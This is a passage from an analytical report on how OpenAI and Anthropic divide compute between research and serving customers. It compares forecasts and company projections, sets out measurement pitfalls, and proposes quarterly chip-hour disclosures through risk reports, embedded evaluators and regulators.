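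The forecast's split for 2024 was partly right. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on other research compute that year. Inference was about 31% of the total, close to the forecast's 33%. But Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only a minority of the research spending, whereas the forecast gives training runs ten times as much compute as experiments. The categories don't match exactly, because some of what Dean counts as training runs may have been failed or unreleased models. Even so, much of the shift toward experiments that the forecast predicts had probably happened before 2025.

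Research's share fell at OpenAI in 2025 and rose at Anthropic in the following year. Dean expected it to rise by only about five points between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's increase of perhaps 15 points was much faster than that, and OpenAI's fall contradicted the forecast. Neither change tests the larger shift he expected in 2027.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the AI Futures Project's review of the early predictions in its own scenario. It found that compute was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Across all the quantitative measures, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The review doesn't discuss how chips are divided between research and customers.

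The AI Futures Project calculates that at the observed pace, and with slower growth in compute and staff, the scenario would reach fully automated coding in mid-2028 and superintelligence in mid-2030, instead of both in 2027. Dean tied his shares to those milestones, so moving them by the same amount would put the 13% serving share in about mid-2030. A serving share well above 13% at the end of 2027 would therefore be weak evidence against his reasoning.

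The grading dates from early 2026, and the gap on one of the measures it marked as behind is now much smaller. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment found that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though the two measures aren't identical.

Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describe the group's later scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, as a proposal for what should happen, not a prediction. It therefore doesn't replace the group's forecast.

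### What OpenAI and Anthropic told investors

OpenAI, by contrast, expected in February 2026 to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). Training would be about 66% of the total.

Estimating the split in each year also requires serving costs and the training costs for later years. Serving costs can be calculated from revenue and gross margin, and OpenAI expected a gross margin between 52% and 67%. The method works for 2025, when a margin of 33% on revenue of $13.1 billion implies serving costs of $8.8 billion, about half of OpenAI's compute spending. The later training costs come from a press report quoted in *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post on Instapundit. The report gives $121 billion for 2028, slightly more for 2029 and less than "$100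 million" for 2030, which must mean $100 billion. These figures fit the total in The Decoder, since subtracting the training costs for 2026 through 2028 from that total leaves about $222 billion for 2029 and 2030 combined.

| OpenAI's projection | Revenue | Training compute | Serving cost (estimate) | Research share (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $30 billion | $32 billion | $10–14 billion | 69–76% |
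| 2027 | $62 billion | $65 billion | $20–30 billion | 69–76% |
| 2030 | $275 billion | Just under $100 billion | $91–132 billion | 43–52% |

At the start of 2026, OpenAI was therefore planning to raise its research share from about half to around 70%, and later to let it fall back to about half. The blog post gives a lower training figure for 2026, just over $25 billion, which would put that year's share at 63 to 72%. OpenAI's projection for 2027 is not far below the 77 to 83% in Dean's forecast. Dean's forecast stops at the end of 2027, so the two can't be compared after that.

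OpenAI prepared these projections for investors while it was seeking more than $100 billion, so it had an interest in showing that heavy spending on research would eventually end. In the projections, a fall in training costs helps OpenAI reach a positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030. Nothing in the reported figures suggests that OpenAI tried to estimate what automated researchers would be worth.

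The projections also change quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing from 2025 through 2030. By July 2026 the figure was $856 billion, up from about $600 billion in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). These totals may not all cover the same costs, which could also explain why two different figures circulated in February.

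CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) gives the revenue in the July projection, a cumulative $840 billion through 2030, but not the split between serving and research. At the margins OpenAI expected in February, serving would cost $277 billion to $403 billion. If the rest of the $856 billion went to research, its share over the five years would be 53 to 68%. The research share in the newer plan could therefore be about the same as in the older one or noticeably lower.

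Published projections for Anthropic imply that research will take a falling share of its compute spending. In 2025 the company expected revenue of up to $70 billion in 2028 and a gross margin of 75% after counting free users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025). Serving would then cost $17.5 billion. According to Instapundit's source, Anthropic's training costs would pass $30 billion only in 2029, so research would take at most 63% of compute spending in 2028. With revenue near $150 billion in 2029 and the same margin, the share would be around 45%.

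That plan is already out of date. Anthropic expected revenue of $15.2 billion for 2026 and earned more than that in the first six months. Its margin of 85% was also above the 77% it had hoped to reach on paying customers in 2028. The AI Futures Project reports that outside forecasters were also too low, with respondents to a survey of forecasts for 2025 underestimating the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two. Forecasting the split requires a good forecast of customer demand, and demand forecasts have mostly been too low so far.

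### Analysts' forecasts that inference will dominate

Market analysts usually forecast global spending on training and inference. S&P Global's *AI infrastructure results in 2025 top expectations, forecast upgraded* (2026) projects that inference will overtake training in 2027.

| World revenue from AI infrastructure | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | $101 billion (30%) | $532 billion (46%) |
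| Training and fine-tuning | $127 billion (38%) | $336 billion (29%) |
| Collecting and preparing data | $109 billion (32%) | $295 billion (25%) |

S&P Global bases its forecast on the expectation that businesses will move from AI trials to widespread use of agents, which run models almost continuously. The forecast draws on interviews with 163 suppliers, who know their own orders but also benefit when buyers expect the market to grow. It covers storage, networking and software as well as chips, so its percentages are not shares of compute. Even in this forecast, inference accounts for less than half of revenue in 2030.

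A forecast like this can be right even if AI companies shift strongly to research, because research uses inference too. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, 45% of the leading company's compute goes to synthetic data, AI researchers, serving and monitoring, which are all mostly inference. Serving alone takes only 13%.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasters measuring different things.

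| Forecast | What it covers | Predicted split | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | Chips at one leading company | 83% research in late 2027 | Automated researchers need compute for experiments |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Its own spending | About 70% research in 2026 and 2027, about half in 2030 | Sales eventually outgrow training costs |
| Anthropic, 2025 and later | Its own spending | At most 63% research in 2028, about 45% in 2029 | Revenue grows faster than training costs |
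| Inference Magazine | Compute in new data centres | 40% training and experiments | Profit from customers has to pay for research |
| S&P Global | World infrastructure revenue | 46% inference in 2030 | Businesses deploy agents |

The clearest disagreement is still between Dean and Inference Magazine, over whether a company would give up sales to run more experiments. The two companies' projections fall between these positions and depend on sales growing fast enough for research to become a smaller share of spending.

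## What further data would show

Four explanations of how AI companies divide their chips still fit much of the published evidence:

- Automated research draws chips away from customers, because each chip can achieve more in research than before.
- Customer demand keeps most chips in serving, because better AI also sells for more.
- The split stays roughly stable, because better products and more customers make each other more valuable.
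- Research temporarily absorbs chips that companies bought ahead of demand, and the chips move to serving once sales catch up.

The table shows what each explanation predicts. The last column rates how well each observation separates them.

| | Automated research | Customer demand | Stable split | Early purchases | Separates them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research share | Rises for years | Stays flat or falls as sales grow | Moves a few points, then returns | Rises when new chips arrive, then falls | Only over several years |
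| Part of research compute that runs AI researchers | Rises | May rise at the expense of other research | May rise at the expense of other research | May rise while chips are spare | No, fits all four |
| Usage limits and prices | Limits stay tight and prices high as research grows | Limits ease as customers get the new chips | Both follow total supply | Limits ease and prices fall while the research share is high | Yes |
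| Chips rented to rivals | Developers with good automated researchers keep or reclaim their chips | Chips go to the developers with the most sales | No clear prediction | Developers with spare chips rent them out | Partly |
| Progress per unit of research compute | Holds steady or rises as research grows | Too low to justify taking chips from customers | Can change without affecting the split | Falls as research absorbs spare chips | Yes |

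At least for a few quarters, either automated research or compute bought ahead of demand could explain a rising research share. Early purchases are a poor explanation for Anthropic's rising share in the first half of 2026, because customers were waiting for capacity, but they could explain later increases. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the chips. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, and quarterly growth had slowed to 47%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If sales fall behind these spending commitments, a higher research share in 2027 would be weak evidence of automated research.

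Data on usage limits would help settle this, because a company with spare chips has little reason to make paying customers wait. Prices are harder to interpret because they also fall when models become more efficient. A price cut that lowers the gross margin is better evidence of spare capacity or stronger competition than one that leaves the margin unchanged.

However, a company that fears losing a race might also keep customers waiting, even if its AI agents contribute little to research. Progress per unit of research compute can distinguish this case from automated research. In the model Tadepalli used, this measure falls sharply when a company adds research chips but AI doesn't help with the research.

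The share of research compute that runs AI research agents could stay small even if a lot of compute shifts to research. In Dean's forecast, it grows only from under 2% in 2024 to about 7% in late 2027. The timing of this growth would be more informative than its size. If automated research causes the shift, the agents' compute should start growing before research's share of all compute rises, or at the same time.

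SpaceX's contract with Anthropic offers a public test of the row on rented chips. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). If SpaceX cancelled and used the chips to run its own research agents, that would support the automated research explanation, but cancelling to rent them to a higher-paying customer would not.

A sudden jump in an AI company's sales could show whether customer demand determines how it splits chips between research and serving, or whether that split is stable. If demand determines the split, the research share should fall as the company moves chips to serving. If the split is stable, the company should soon rent enough chips to expand both research and serving.

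### Why shares of spending can mislead

The gap between research's share of spending and its share of the chips can be large when research and serving pay different prices.

**Example – Chips at two prices**

A company spends $10 billion on compute, of which $6.5 billion goes to research and $3.5 billion to serving. Half of the $10 billion buys chips at the normal price, and the other half buys chips at twice that price. If $1 billion buys one unit at the normal price, the company gets 5 units from the first half and 2.5 from the second, or 7.5 in total.

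| Who uses the expensive chips | Research | Serving | Research share of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research uses all of them | 4.0 units | 3.5 units | 53% |
| Both use the same mix | 4.9 units | 2.6 units | 65% |
| Serving uses as many as its budget allows | 5.75 units | 1.75 units | 77% |

In the first row, research spends $5 billion on 2.5 expensive units and its remaining $1.5 billion on 1.5 normal ones. In the last row, serving spends its whole $3.5 billion on 1.75 expensive units, and research gets everything else.

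A company's accounts would be identical in all three cases. It could move from the first row to the last, raising research's share of its chips by 23 percentage points, without changing its reported spending on either use.

The example resembles Anthropic's third quarter, when about half of its compute spending went to expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic hasn't published how much more that capacity costs. If the premium were 50% instead of 100%, research's share of the chips in the example would be between 58% and 72%. The problem would disappear if Anthropic charged every team the same average price for an hour on each chip, but outsiders don't know whether it does.

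### Other measurement traps

Misestimating the compute used to serve free users can cause a much larger error. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $3.17 billion on sales and marketing, which may include the cost of free access. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that most of this sum was fees to the cloud platforms that sell Anthropic's models. An analyst who treated the whole sum as compute for free users would put Anthropic's research share at 38%, but the actual share was at least 66%.

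The treatment of free users will probably matter more at OpenAI, which has more than 900 million weekly users, than at Anthropic. The projected margins that The Decoder reports for Anthropic imply that free users would add only about 6% to the cost of serving paying customers in 2025.

Office work probably made up little of Anthropic's recorded research spending in early 2026. But as agents take over more office work, counting all internal inference as research would make ordinary automation look like a shift to research.

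Anthropic's accounts include the cost of cloud partners' chips, but OpenAI's did not before 2026, which makes the two companies harder to compare. Epoch AI reports that since April 2026 OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI's accounts may leave out this business entirely. Suppliers' filings only partly solve this. Cape Fear Advisors found that they include the two largest arrangements, Google's and Amazon's with Anthropic, only within larger totals.

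Distillation doesn't fit neatly into research or serving. A developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one so that it can serve customers more cheaply. Suppose a developer uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 for serving, then uses 5 more for distillation, which halves the compute it needs for serving. If it counts distillation as research, its research share rises from 60% to 76%, although it is doing no more work on better models.

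Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because a developer counts generating it as research when the data is for its own models and as serving when another company buys the same output.

Training pauses affect quarterly figures more than annual ones. If large training runs normally use a fifth of a company's compute, a two-week pause can lower its research share by about three percentage points over a quarter, but by less than one point over a year. Quarterly figures should therefore include the dates of any long pause.

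Counting chips can also mislead because some are much faster than others. Epoch AI counts an Amazon Trainium2 chip as about 0.66 H100e and an Nvidia GB200 as 2.53. If a company had 100 GB200s in research and 100 Trainium2s in serving, research would have 50% of the chips but 79% of the computing power. H100e is imperfect too, because it leaves out memory speed. The safest approach is to publish hours for each type of chip and let analysts convert them.

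### The smallest useful disclosure

Outsiders could resolve most of these problems if each developer published four figures every quarter, in chip-hours for each type of chip:

1. experiments, training runs and synthetic data
2. inference by AI agents doing research
3. all other internal inference
4. serving outside users, whether or not they pay.

The first two figures add up to research compute. The second should be reported separately because it shows whether AI agents doing research are using more compute. If an agent starts an experiment, the compute that runs the agent belongs in the second figure and the compute that runs the experiment in the first. A chip should count toward the use it is reserved for, even while a job is waiting, because no one else can use it in the meantime. The developer should also state whether the figures include partners' chips and where it counts distillation.

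*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed version that would break compute down into pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Comparing internal inference with external deployment would help separate automation from ordinary company growth. The paper measures compute in calculations, so it misses chips that a team has reserved but isn't using.

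Chan and colleagues think collecting the data would be fairly easy, because AI companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan new capacity. Sorting the work into categories would be harder. They suggest one program to label each job when a researcher submits it and another to label records of internal agent use. Companies might still define the categories differently, so comparing one company's figures over time would be safer than comparing two companies.

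They also propose a simpler measure, the share of research and development spending that goes to compute instead of wages and other costs. Companies could calculate it from existing accounts, and it would reveal less to competitors. But it is a poor substitute for the four figures, because a larger training run or higher chip prices can raise the share just as automated researchers can, and it doesn't cover serving.

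None of these figures measures progress. To measure it, outsiders would also need to know how much compute a developer requires to reach a fixed level of performance. Chan and colleagues consider this less sensitive than how the developer divides its compute. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has already released data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Combined with figures on research compute, data like this could show whether each chip contributes more to progress than before.

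### Who could publish the figures

No rule or public commitment appears to require any developer to publish this split, but several existing arrangements could provide part of it.

#### Listed companies and OpenAI's prospectus

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. US securities rules require listed companies to publish quarterly accounts and explain important changes in their costs, but not to count chip-hours or separate research agents from other research. Anthropic's quarterly reports could therefore update its dollar figures without solving any of the measurement problems. Investors may ask for more detail, since Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

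SpaceX, Google and Meta are also publicly listed, but their frontier developers are parts of much larger companies. These companies' accounts can reveal large rental contracts, as SpaceX's prospectus did, without showing how each developer divides its own chips between AI research and serving products.

OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026. *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a company statement that filing gave it the option to go public sooner. OpenAI has since postponed its listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times. Under US rules, a company that files confidentially must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts marketing its shares to investors, so outsiders may not see OpenAI's until shortly before the sale.

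OpenAI's prospectus should show its research and development spending in 2026, which would test whether the company raised its research share to about 70%, as planned. It might also clarify what OpenAI's projected spending for 2028 includes. Earlier reports called a figure of $121 billion "training costs", while The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* describes a similar sum as computing power for AI research. If the figure covers only training, OpenAI's planned research share could be higher than the projections suggest.

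#### Risk reports

*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) states that Anthropic's safety policy commits it to publishing risk reports every three to six months, with room for outside review. That is often enough to track changes in chip use. The reports already cover automated research because the policy sets a threshold for it, defined as achieving two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year.

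OpenAI's safety framework also has a "High" threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's framework covers models that could greatly speed up AI development. Companies can apply all of these tests without publishing how they divide their compute.

But the figures would make the tests more convincing. If a company reported that AI had doubled its rate of progress, readers would want to know whether it had also quadrupled its research compute. A risk report is a natural place to publish the figures.

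#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers this access, including company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

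Evaluators embedded in AI companies could produce a reliable estimate of how compute is split between products and research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Outsiders who test only the finished model cannot see that use. They also cannot see how much compute goes to research agents, which can run on unreleased models for months.

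However, the published terms do not commit METR to reporting how compute is divided, and Anthropic might object if METR tried to. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of commercially sensitive information that the company can share with evaluators but not with the public. Redactions also removed more than half of the most informative evidence from METR's October assessment.

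The small size of the team is another concern. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This is a good objection to relying on METR for every safety question, but it is weaker here because checking four totals against a sample of job records is a much smaller task.

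OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they didn't get the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. If METR gets similar access at both companies, it could sort their compute into the same categories, which would make the two splits much easier to compare.

All of these arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can see and report. Standards for access and funding are also still unsettled. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already do business together, which could make Accenture's findings less credible.

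#### Regulators

Two existing laws require related disclosures, but a developer could comply with both without revealing how many chips it uses to serve customers or run research agents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Chan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute.

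New rules could yield more data. Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Testers judging how much research AI is doing would have good reason to ask how much compute that research uses.

The US Federal Trade Commission can already order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. It can publish its findings as long as it protects trade secrets. It has opened an inquiry into the AI industry, but it may not ask about compute. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting of compute use, possibly publishing only totals for the industry.

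### How much could remain secret

Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy. The full figures would let competitors work out how much compute a company has and, together with its results, how productively its researchers use it. A sudden rise in experiment compute could also alert competitors to a promising new method.

But some of this information is already public. Anyone can estimate Anthropic's research share from its accounts, and OpenAI chose to publish how quickly its researchers' use of coding agents was growing. Publishing approximate shares would reveal little more about total compute, and combining all experiments and training into one figure would hide individual projects.

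Ranges, rather than exact figures, would be enough to answer some questions. If companies rounded their research shares to the nearest ten percentage points, the data would show a rise from 50% to 70% but not one from 66% to 74%. Ranges of equal width would work badly for research agents, because their share could grow tenfold and still be below 10%. Ranges such as under 1%, 1 to 3%, 3 to 10% and 10 to 30% would show that growth.

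An audited total for all research compute would show whether the research share had risen, but not whether research agents were using more of it. An auditor would need to certify at least two figures, one for research agents and one for all other research. The auditor should also check that all the company's reported uses add up to the compute it paid for. Outside checks matter because a company might understate automation to avoid regulation, a risk that Chan and colleagues raise, or overstate it to impress investors.

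Industry totals would protect individual companies better, but only if enough companies took part. If the total covered just OpenAI and Anthropic, each could subtract its own figures and learn the other's. Even with all five frontier developers, a single total would mix changes in how each company divides its compute between products and research with shifts of compute from one company to another. The organisation collecting the data should therefore publish the two effects separately.

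A company could also reduce its risk by publishing its figures late. A three-month delay might hide a current project and still leave the figures useful, but with a year's delay the shift could be largely over before anyone outside the companies knew about it.
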